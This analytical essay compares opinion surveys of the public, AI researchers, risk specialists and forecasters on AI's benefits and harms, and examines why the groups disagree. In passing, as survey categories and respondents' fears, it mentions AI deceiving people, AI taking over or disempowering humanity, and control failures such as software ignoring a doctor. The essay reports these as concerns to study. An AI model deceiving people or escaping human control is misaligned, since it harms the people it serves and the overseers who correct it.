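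Chatbot users mostly report good experiences. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of all adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% of adults said chatbots hurt it. For creativity, 21% of adults said chatbots helped and 11% said they hurt. Yet 53% told Pew in 2025 that AI would make people in general less creative. Many people evidently fear what AI will do to others more than what it is doing to them. Young adults, however, are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their own creativity as that they help it.

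### What the wording changes

Poll results depend on the question, and AI polls ask quite different ones. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys, all with probability samples. In each, more people gave a negative answer about AI than a positive one.

The ratio of pessimists to optimists varied widely between polls. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one. Annenberg asked about AI's effect on the country over ten years, and 39% expected it to be negative and 18% positive, or about two to one. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse, a ratio of less than two to one.

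Roser attributes much of the difference to Pew's middle option, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose. Without such an option, many of these people have to choose a side, and some choose the positive one. The questions also differed in subject, since one was about people's feelings about daily life and the other was about their forecast for the country. A headline could safely say that pessimists outnumber optimists, but the six-to-one ratio owes a lot to Pew's wording.

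Roser's evidence doesn't fully support his title, though, because all five surveys asked about AI in general. The result can reverse when the question is about science. In *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 45% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% that it would make life worse. Annenberg found that 57% expected AI to be good for medical research and 16% bad. Even so, 70% of the Wisconsin respondents also expected harmful unintended outcomes.

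### Fear for human survival

Concern about existential risk extends beyond AI insiders to much of the public. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. According to Roser, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%.

Roser interprets this as 73% believing there is a risk. That may be fair, but it doesn't mean they consider the risk large, since a homeowner can be somewhat concerned about fire without expecting one. The timing may also have raised the figure, because Quinnipiac released the poll three weeks after an Anthropic researcher's resignation put extinction in the news.

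Fewer people agree when a poll's wording is stricter. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, in a poll that the magazine The Argument finished in early June, before the alarm. Taken literally, "likely" implies a higher probability than the figure of over 10% given by Anthropic's head of alignment science, though people rarely use the word so exactly.

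Working in technology seems to make little difference to this fear. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, compared with 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry. That group is much broader than AI insiders and presumably includes many people who worked in office IT support.

So the public shares the safety specialists' fear, but may not put it first. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Brian O'Neill said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. In Pew's open answers of 2025, only 9% of those who rated the risks high, or about 5% of all adults, mentioned AI taking over. The gap in priorities may therefore remain, but in a weaker form than Wiblin described, because many people who worry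 about skills or work will also say they worry about extinction when a pollster asks.

An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found a similar mix. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Roughly half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

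Respondents could call every goal important without having to trade one off against another. "Human control" could also mean anything from preventing a machine takeover to having a person approve a loan. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who took part, said his main worry was job loss, including the loss of his own job. He then brought up *The Terminator*, so he apparently feared a machine takeover as well.

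The result on speed is better supported, because Pew had asked a similar question in February and found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

### Parties and countries

Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats, but the gap has since reversed. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the two parties were level, at 50% and 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. In Pew's next figures, from a June 2026 survey published that September, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than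 excited.

In 2023, 52% of all adults were concerned and the gap between the parties was 15 points, so roughly 60% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats must have been concerned. Since then, concern has fallen among Republicans and risen among Democrats by about the same amount, which is another reason the national average has stayed level. A Republican president who favours AI development took office during that period. This may explain the shift, since partisans often take their cue from the president, but Pew's figures can't show that it does.

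Democrats and Republicans differ more on what to do about AI than on how they feel about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, though YouGov draws its samples from people who signed up to take polls. Democrats have also become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

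Neither party has yet benefited politically from public concern about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, but few people thought either party would handle it better. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, so a candidate of either party who promised to slow it down would find many supporters.

Wiblin guessed that insiders were out of touch with the public both in the United States and around the world. People in other countries share some of the pessimism. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert and colleagues, 2026) covers a Pew survey of 37 countries, in which concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. Americans are among the more worried. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, noted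 that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew had surveyed a year earlier. However, all of Pew's experts lived in the United States, so for other countries these surveys measure only the public's side of the gap. The gap could still be wide in a country where the public is calm if its experts are very optimistic.

### Concern that does not decide votes

None of these figures measures how important voters consider AI compared with other issues. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put it among their two most important issues. Of those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten (25% of all voters) left AI out of their top two.

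Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which is too harsh. A voter may believe that AI will probably end badly and that her vote cannot change this, though it might affect her health insurance. Or she may give the pollster the alarming answer without having thought much about the question. In either case, a candidate would gain little by talking to her about extinction.

The 6% figure also bears on the first premises of Wiblin's argument, because it means that at most about a third of the voters who gave AI priority also thought extinction likely. The rest must have had other reasons. Worry about work is an obvious possibility, though the poll doesn't show that it was one of them.

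A list of voters' top issues can also miss AI's influence, because a voter who names jobs or the cost of living may be thinking partly of AI. Konduparty reported that 53% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of June 2026 worried that AI could put them or someone they lived with out of work. The worry was more common among Democrats (61%) than among Republicans (47%). When Annenberg asked a narrower question in the spring, about losing one's own job or hours, 29% of adults were worried, as were 44% of those aged 30 to 49.

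Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* reported an Axios and Generation Lab poll in which 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. The article added that research finds such losses are much rarer than people think. But someone who blames AI for his brother's dismissal may vote on that belief even if the real cause was a fall in sales.

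The Argument's poll also predates the events of September, so the 6% could be out of date. People's general opinion of AI may not reliably predict when they will act on it. Between the spring and summer of 2026, Annenberg found no clear change in the share of people who expected AI to harm the country, but opposition to building data centres nearby rose sharply among the same people.

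## What AI researchers say worries them most

In 2025 Pew let the public describe AI's main danger in their own words, but in 2024 it had given experts only a list of dangers to rate. A team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers an open question, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 4,260 people who had written papers on AI.

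The team took names from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, and emailed 99,516 authors in June and July 2024. The 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey. Only about 5% finished it, and the 4,260 people in the analysis were about 4% of those invited. Men made up 81%, and more than three quarters worked at universities or research organisations, so we learn little more from UCL than from Pew about staff at the companies that build the most advanced models.

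### Far apart on benefits, close on harms

To compare researchers with the public, the UCL team reused questions that the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) had asked the British public in 2023. Only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Another 87% of researchers and 57% of the public thought the benefits were greater or the two were about equal. Excluding the 15% of the public and the few researchers who gave neither answer, the 19-point gap over whether the risks are greater widens to about 24 points. The groups were even further apart on whether AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, with 36% of the public and fewer than 1% of researchers thinking it could not.

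Yet when researchers and the public chose possible harms from the same list, their top three were the same: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. It is surprising that researchers ranked social contact higher, because in Pew's survey Americans were much more worried than experts about people losing touch with one another. But a ranking doesn't show how many people chose each item, so the British public may still worry about isolation more than researchers do.

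The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries, while the members of the public were all in the UK. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between the answers of researchers in the UK and those of researchers elsewhere.

*Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Luye Bao, 2022) found a similar pattern in the United States before ChatGPT existed. In the survey it analysed, 2,199 US-based scientists who had published on AI rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). A sample of 2,700 US adults had answered the same questions in 2020. The table gives the average ratings.

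| Effect of AI | Scientists, 2022 | US adults, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve people's health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Help fight terrorism | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Increase national security | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Reduce bias in human decisions | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Displace workers | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
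| Worsen inequality | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Change what it means to be human | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Both groups averaged 4.6 across the five harms. Across the five benefits, the scientists averaged 4.8 and the public 3.9. So the scientists were more optimistic almost entirely because they expected more good from AI.

But Bao asked how likely people thought each harm was, not how much it worried them. A scientist who thinks job losses are likely may not worry much about them, like some of Pew's experts. The two surveys are also old and were done two years apart. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that US adults' views in October 2025 were similar to those in its 2022 report.

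Bao then used a statistical method that sorts people by the pattern of their answers. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw high risks and high benefits. Another 23% saw high benefits and low risks, and 21%, the sceptics, saw high risks and low benefits. Among the public, 29% saw both as high, and no group saw high benefits and low risks. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao and two co-authors wrote in a 2025 article that 4% of the public did see high benefits and low risks, and that under 10% of scientists were sceptics. The size of some groups evidently depends on how the analyst draws the boundaries, but the share of scientists who saw high risks and high benefits was 41% in both analyses.

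One of these scientists may well tell a pollster that AI will do more good than harm, and so be counted as an optimist. She may still agree with nearly everything a worried voter says about AI's dangers.

### The researchers' own answers

The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team first tried using software to group the answers by topic, but it proved unhelpful. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and sorted them into 65 categories. The team discussed and refined these, then sorted all the answers into 51 categories, including leftovers. An answer could count towards up to three categories, so the shares add up to well over 100%.

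The table shows the eight most common categories and three less common ones that matter for the comparison with the public.

| Researchers' main worry | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Effects on society in general | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
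| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Loss of skills | 2.3% |

No single worry dominates, partly because the categories are so narrow. "Malicious use" means deliberate harm and "misuse" means using AI wrongly or inappropriately, but the team placed one answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands" under misuse when it could just as easily have counted as malicious use. Nearly a quarter of the researchers gave an answer about people using AI maliciously, wrongly, too much or too trustingly.

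O'Donovan and colleagues had no answers from the public to the same question. The nearest equivalent is an open question that Pew asked in 2025, only of Americans who had already rated AI's risks as high. Job loss was about equally common in both sets of answers, named by 7% of the researchers and 9% of those Americans. But 22% of the Americans Pew asked, or roughly one in eight of all US adults, mentioned people depending on AI, thinking less or becoming lazy, while only 2.3% of the researchers named the loss of skills. Adding overuse, blind trust in AI and lost creativity raises the researchers' figure to at most about 10%, and most of those extra answers are probably not about people losing abilities. So the two groups may agree when shown a list of harms and still name different ones when asked an open question.

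More researchers named the public's misunderstanding of AI as their biggest worry than named existential risk. One was most worried about people's "inability" to recognise that the term AI currently describes statistical methods rather than something intelligent. Researchers in companies were more likely than other researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Some insiders apparently do realise how differently the public sees AI and attribute the difference to ignorance, which complicates Wiblin's premise that insiders are unaware of it.

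### Whether few researchers fear extinction

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% figure as a corrective to the attention that politicians and the media give existential risk. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's term for a technology that people can control, as opposed to a potential superintelligence. The answers show that researchers seldom think of extinction first, but the broader conclusion needs more support.

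The categories split up related fears. The team counted existential risk separately from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Its example of disempowerment is the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which a safety specialist would call an existential risk. Together the five categories come to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers were counted in more than one, so they could exceed the 10.6% for malicious use. But not all these answers are about catastrophe. Someone worried about control might be thinking of hospital software that ignores a doctor. The true figure for fear of losing control of AI on a large scale is probably between 3% and 12%.

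A more serious problem is that naming one top worry doesn't imply that the others are small. Suppose a researcher is certain that fake videos will damage elections in the next few years, and also thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will eventually kill everyone. She could reasonably answer "fake videos" because that harm is certain and will come soon. UCL would count her among the 97% who did not name existential risk, even though a one in ten chance of extinction is enormous.

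Earlier surveys suggest that there are many such researchers. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked 2,778 AI researchers to put a probability on AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, roughly 40% of the respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that someone gives to an AI catastrophe.)

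O'Donovan and colleagues object to that survey, which was run by an organisation concerned with existential risk. They think asking researchers for a probability treats them as forecasters with special access to the future and conceals how uncertain they are. The criticism is fair, because someone who has never thought about extinction will still write down a number if the form requires one. But UCL's question can understate concern, because it gives people no way to report a serious worry that comes second.

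In Field's own survey of 111 AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Just over half of the researchers in UCL's survey (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. The UCL team didn't define the term, which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. This result is also hard to square with the view that AI is a "normal technology" like the internet, though perhaps many of the 51% think such AI is a century away or expect it to be as manageable as other software. Those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

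Both sets of answers may also be out of date. The researchers replied in mid-2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026 and the public alarm of September 2026. If more of them now think that very powerful AI is close, more may put extinction first. The ONS figures on the public are from 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) is a newer survey of the British public, but it mostly covers particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition and assessing cancer risk, so it doesn't directly update the ONS figures.

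### People who study AI's risks for a living

Specialists in AI risk should be the insiders most likely to worry about quite different things from the public. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 of them about 24 risks. The panel included policy advisers and researchers in AI ethics as well as technical specialists. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own.

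They first assumed that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI's risks over the next five years. On average, they expected the most severe harm from these five:

- dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons
- a race between AI developers or states
- weapons and cyberattacks
- the concentration of power
- false information

The averages for the five ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order is close to meaningless. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at over 20% both for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

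"Catastrophe" here covers more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. A cyberattack that caused losses that large would qualify even if nobody died. The figures are not estimates of extinction, so they can't be compared with those of AI Impacts.

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, followed by concentration of power (24%) and disinformation and influence (22%). The public also worries about false information and about people using AI to harm others, and anger about the power of AI companies is central to what Sun calls AI populism.

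The specialists differ more clearly from the public in the risks they rank lower. Overreliance on AI, which in this study includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, ranked eighth among their top concerns and 20th for severity. The severity scale may have contributed to the 20th-place ranking, because a million deaths are easier to imagine from a weapon than from people gradually losing the habit of thinking for themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the scale may suit some risks better than others.

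They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, which may well be the risks that alarm them most. Only nine panel members worked at companies developing the most advanced AI.

Technical safety researchers may differ from other insiders more than this panel does. Field asked respondents whether people overstate catastrophic risks, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. But only about ten safety researchers responded, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme Field belonged to.

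### Training AI on other people's work

Researchers and the public both put the use of data without consent among their top three harms, but they may disagree about whether an AI company needs permission to use somebody's work. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found that 31% of AI practitioners and 4% of the public would let companies train models without explicit consent. Loakman and Lin discuss this result in terms of copyrighted work, but their question was about "publicly available data", such as social media posts and YouTube videos, much of which is under copyright.

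Loakman and Lin suspect a conflict of interest, because practitioners may earn more if they can build products quickly, while many other people risk losing their jobs to those products. This explanation is plausible, and it applies Frey's argument about income to a particular dispute. But the survey covered only 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, so the 31% represents about 24 practitioners. Participants were recruited in 2025 through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a website where people fill in one another's surveys.

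The members of the public who took part were also unusually hostile to AI, since 83% thought its present effect on society was negative. Among the practitioners, 51% expected its long-term effect to be negative, whereas only 9% of the researchers UCL surveyed had thought the risks outweighed the benefits. This difference probably arose because people recruited in this way are unrepresentative, though practitioners may have become more pessimistic within a year.

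In UCL's much larger survey, one in four researchers would let companies train on any publicly available text or images, close to Loakman and Lin's 31%. But 47% of researchers in academic jobs and 43% of those in industry wanted companies to get explicit permission. In a 2023 survey of the British public, 37% wanted this and 25% didn't know. Among people with an opinion, about half of the public and nearly as many researchers favour explicit permission, so the real disagreement is probably much smaller than the gap between 31% and 4%.

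The researchers UCL surveyed also shared some of the public's distrust of the industry. Most thought technology companies have too much influence over the priorities of AI research, and two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for those systems' effects. A campaign to make AI companies pay for the work they use, or for the damage they do, could win support from many researchers.

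### Which insiders have different priorities

Most AI researchers appear to worry about roughly the same harms as the public, with disinformation and criminal uses near the top. The clearest exception is the loss of skills, which is disempowerment in the ordinary sense. It was the leading fear among worried Americans, but researchers rarely name it.

Specialists in AI risk differ from the public more than other researchers do. They give more weight to weapons, dangerous capabilities and races between developers, and less to people's dependence on AI. Wiblin's priorities are probably fairly close to theirs, and he may have mistaken these priorities for those of AI insiders in general.

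These surveys provide almost no evidence about the people who run AI companies, whose priorities matter most to Wiblin's claim that the political debate will surprise them.

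## Why the two groups judge the same technology differently

Most of the surveys so far asked people one question about each topic, so they measure the disagreement without explaining it. Someone who expects AI to harm their country may foresee different events than an AI researcher does, or may foresee the same events and dislike them more. A study from RWTH Aachen University in Germany helps separate these possibilities because its participants judged each of many possible developments in several ways.

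*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics who work on AI. (The abstract gives 1,110, but the study recruited 1,354 people and excluded 254.) The journal AI & Society published the study in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. The answers date from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, according to *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026).

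The team wrote 71 short scenarios for the next ten years, ranging from "AI improves our health" to "AI destroys humanity". Each participant rated 15 of them, chosen at random, on how likely the scenario was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it if it came true. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

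| Average rating | AI experts | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Personal risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Even the experts' average for overall value is slightly negative, mostly because the list contains many unpleasant scenarios, so only the differences between the groups are very informative.

The expert sample is the weaker of the two. Brauner and colleagues wrote to about 450 researchers, including their own collaborators, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Most participants worked in Germany, and fewer than half described themselves as experts or recognised authorities. The rest said they were well informed or had basic knowledge.

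### Expecting, rating and weighing

Two people can judge an AI development differently because they disagree about whether it will happen, or about how risky or useful it would be. Even if they agree on all of that, they can still judge it differently because one gives risk more weight. These scenarios from the study show how the disagreement varies.

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Value, experts | Value, public |
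|---|---|---|---|---|
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | +26 | −48 | −44 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +3 | −34 |
| decides on medical treatments | +47 | +30 | +39 | −15 |
| improves our health | +69 | +20 | +56 | +24 |
| prefers certain groups of people | +67 | +13 | −59 | −33 |

The two groups would dislike AI making people lonelier about equally, and their disagreement is almost entirely about whether it will happen, which the public expects and the experts don't. On jobs, they largely agree about what will happen but judge it differently. Both think AI will probably destroy many jobs, and they rate the personal risk almost identically (+46 and +49), but the experts see some benefit in it and are neutral overall, while the public is clearly against it.

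Only about 25 experts rated any one scenario, so a difference between the groups needs to be roughly 25 points before it means much.

To find out how people weigh risk against benefit, Brauner and colleagues used regression, a method that finds the equation which best predicts one rating from others. They averaged each person's ratings over the 15 scenarios and predicted the person's overall value from his or her ratings of risk and benefit. On the −100 to +100 scale, the equations are:

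Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

The first number in each equation is the value a person would give if they rated both risk and benefit at zero. The other numbers are the weights on risk and benefit. Ten extra points of risk lower the value by about two points for an expert and nearly four for a member of the public.

Suppose an expert and a member of the public both rate a system that screens job applicants at +80 for risk and +20 for benefit. The experts' equation gives −10.1 − 15.6 + 12.5, or about −13. The public's gives −3.6 − 28.9 + 14.1, or about −18. The member of the public likes the system less, even though they agree about its risk and benefit.

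The order reverses for safer systems. If both people rate a translation tool 0 for risk and +50 for benefit, the equations give +21 for the expert and +32 for the member of the public.

The public's lower average rating of AI isn't explained by how the two groups weigh risk against benefit. Brauner and colleagues emphasise that experts discount risk, because in their equation benefit counts about three times as much as risk, compared with only twice as much in the public's. But putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives −20, almost exactly the public's actual rating. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's equation gives about zero, slightly above the experts' actual rating. The gap would therefore have been at least as wide if both groups had shared either equation.

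The gap must then come from the ratings themselves, mainly the ratings of benefit. The groups are 20.5 points apart on benefit and 15.4 on risk, and benefit also has more weight in both equations. With either equation, benefit accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference in overall value. Bao's American surveys supported the same conclusion.

The difference in weights is also less certain than it seems. Brauner and colleagues ran a second regression that compared scenarios instead of people, and in it the two groups' weights on risk were nearly the same (−0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public). When experts compare uses of AI, they apparently rate the riskier ones lower by about as much as the public does.

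The ratings of risk and usefulness may also not be separate judgements. Members of the public who rated AI as risky also tended to rate it as useless, and this tendency was about twice as strong as among experts. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, in which people let a good or bad feeling about something shape their estimates of both its risks and its benefits. The public put the personal risk of AI creating many jobs at +29, which makes little sense unless people were rating AI in general. They also rated AI supervising their private lives as worse than AI destroying humanity (−51 against −43).

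Haste may partly explain why the public's ratings covered a narrower range than the experts'. The study's median participant gave 75 ratings in under ten minutes, and careless answers from the public would pull its averages towards the middle. Brauner and colleagues instead take the experts' wider range as a sign of more discriminating thought. They also write that the public felt more negatively than experts about AI destroying humanity, but their table of ratings shows the reverse, with experts at −81.

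### Different expectations about speed

Experts may expect more benefit from AI than the public does because they expect more from it in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions its panel made in April and May 2026. The median expert expected that by 2030 an AI model would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median "superforecaster", someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, expected this by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

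The panel also predicted how long a task AI could complete at that success rate by the end of 2026. The public's median was 3 hours, and the experts' was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the public had expected too little, at least on this measure.

But people who expect faster progress should expect more harm as well as more good, and the Institute's experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%. They most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

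Whether the public is more worried than insiders seems to depend on the risk in question. The public rated AI as riskier than insiders did in the Aachen study, but thought a disaster less likely in the Institute's survey. Both results can be true because the Aachen question was about risk to the respondent personally. A cashier can doubt that AI will bring down a power grid and still be fairly sure that she will lose her job to it.

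The Institute also asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, a question close to Pew's from 2024. Among experts, 57.5% expected the effect to be positive, almost the same as in Pew's survey, but so did 42.0% of the public, compared with 17% in Pew's. This doesn't establish that the gap has closed, because Pew's own surveys show no such rise in the public's enthusiasm, and people who agree to fill in long forecasting surveys are probably unusual.

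Forecasts about the economy differ even less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in each of the five groups predicted annual growth of 2.5%, and people disagreed much more within groups than between them. Despite the same median forecast, economists and the public wanted different policies. Only 13.7% of the economists supported a government job guarantee and 37.4% a universal basic income, while the public favoured both.

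### Whether insiders are optimistic because they gain

If AI makes insiders richer or more respected, they have a reason to think well of it. Pew found that most experts, but only a quarter of the public, expected AI to benefit them personally. Similarly, in the Aachen ratings, when the scenario was that AI "threatens my professional future", the experts rated the risk at −13 and the public at +15. The experts may be right, since the question was about personal risk and AI may threaten a computer science professor less than a translator.

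Direct self-interest does not explain the superforecasters' optimism. Most of them presumably have no special stake in AI, yet 69.8% expected it to be good for the United States, a larger share than among the experts. This suggests that a person can reach the insiders' view without a financial stake in AI. Superforecasters may still be well-educated people who expect to benefit from new technology, so self-interest in this looser sense can't be ruled out.

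The growth forecasts also count against a crude version of the self-interest explanation, in which working at an AI company inflates people's expectations. Karger and colleagues found that the median employee of such a company expected the same growth as everybody else. Self-interest seems more likely to affect how people feel about a result than what result they predict. The experts' neutral response to AI destroying many jobs is what one would expect if they thought other people would lose those jobs.

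### Whether enthusiasts choose the field

A person who finds AI exciting at 18 is more likely to study it, so the experts may have been optimists before they knew anything about it. This would explain why academics with little financial stake in AI are hopeful. It would also mean that the experts' optimism is no better informed than anyone else's.

The same argument can explain the pessimists. Many safety specialists chose their work because AI frightened them. People may therefore enter the field because they believe AI will matter a great deal, for good or ill, rather than because they believe it will be good. The Aachen experts fit this description fairly well. They were much keener than the public on AI making society more sustainable (+67 against +8), but also more hostile to AI watching people's behaviour in public (−51 against −22).

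The best test would be to ask students about AI before they choose a subject and again some years later. If the future AI researchers were already more hopeful at the start, self-selection would explain at least part of the gap. An easier test is to compare newcomers with veterans, because optimism that comes from the work itself should grow with experience. Brauner and colleagues recorded how long each expert had worked on AI and put their data online, so someone could try this, though the sample of 119 experts is rather small. Disillusioned researchers may also have left the field, which would make the remaining veterans more hopeful on average even if the work hadn't changed their views.

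### Skilled adults and learning children

Wiblin's contrast between experts' sense of empowerment and the public's fears for children suggests another explanation, that the two groups are picturing different people. An engineer judges AI by what it does for her own work, while a parent pictures a ten-year-old who is still learning.

Experts seem to think of AI as an assistant. In the Aachen study they rated the chance that AI "supports me as a helper in my tasks" at +87, compared with the public's +39. They also liked the idea of AI teaching students (+22), while the public disliked it (−12). According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 72.7% of experts and 48.6% of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems.

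Daily use alone doesn't explain the experts' outlook, because frequent users among the public share it only in part. Annenberg's heavy users were as pessimistic about jobs as its non-users. Experts do consider what AI might do to people outside work, and 68.4% of the Institute's experts expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, slightly more than the 66.7% of the public who did.

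Worry about children may also reflect a general pattern in how people perceive risk. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* notes that parents fear child abductions more than other people do, although the danger is the same. A survey could test whether experts and the public have different people in mind by asking each respondent how AI will affect a trained accountant and how it will affect a child learning arithmetic. If the two groups agreed about each case, much of their disagreement about AI's effect on "people" would be a misunderstanding.

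### Dread and the inability to refuse

Since the 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues have studied why people fear some dangers more than the death toll seems to justify. In one study they asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a panel of risk experts ranked it 20th.

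Errors about the number of deaths only partly explained the public's judgements of risk. When Slovic's team asked people to describe each hazard, they expressed dread of nuclear power and called its risks involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but patients were used to them and agreed to have them, and people judged them much less risky. Ratings of dread, together with how likely an accident was to kill, predicted the public's judgements of risk almost perfectly.

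AI has several of the qualities that people dreaded in nuclear power. It is unfamiliar, its inventors say it could be catastrophic, and it can be hard to refuse, as when an employer uses it to read job applications. According to Nieman Reports, people also fear a risk more when they have less trust in those who expose them to it or those who should protect them from it. Pew found widespread distrust of AI companies and of the government's ability to regulate them.

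The Aachen scenarios support this as an explanation of which uses people dislike. In an exploratory analysis that Petrova describes, the scenarios fell into two main clusters. One contained supportive systems such as health monitors, which both groups mostly approved of, and the other contained systems that make political decisions or direct warfare. The German public gave a value of +18 to AI conversation partners in elderly care and −46 to AI that decides on hiring and dismissal.

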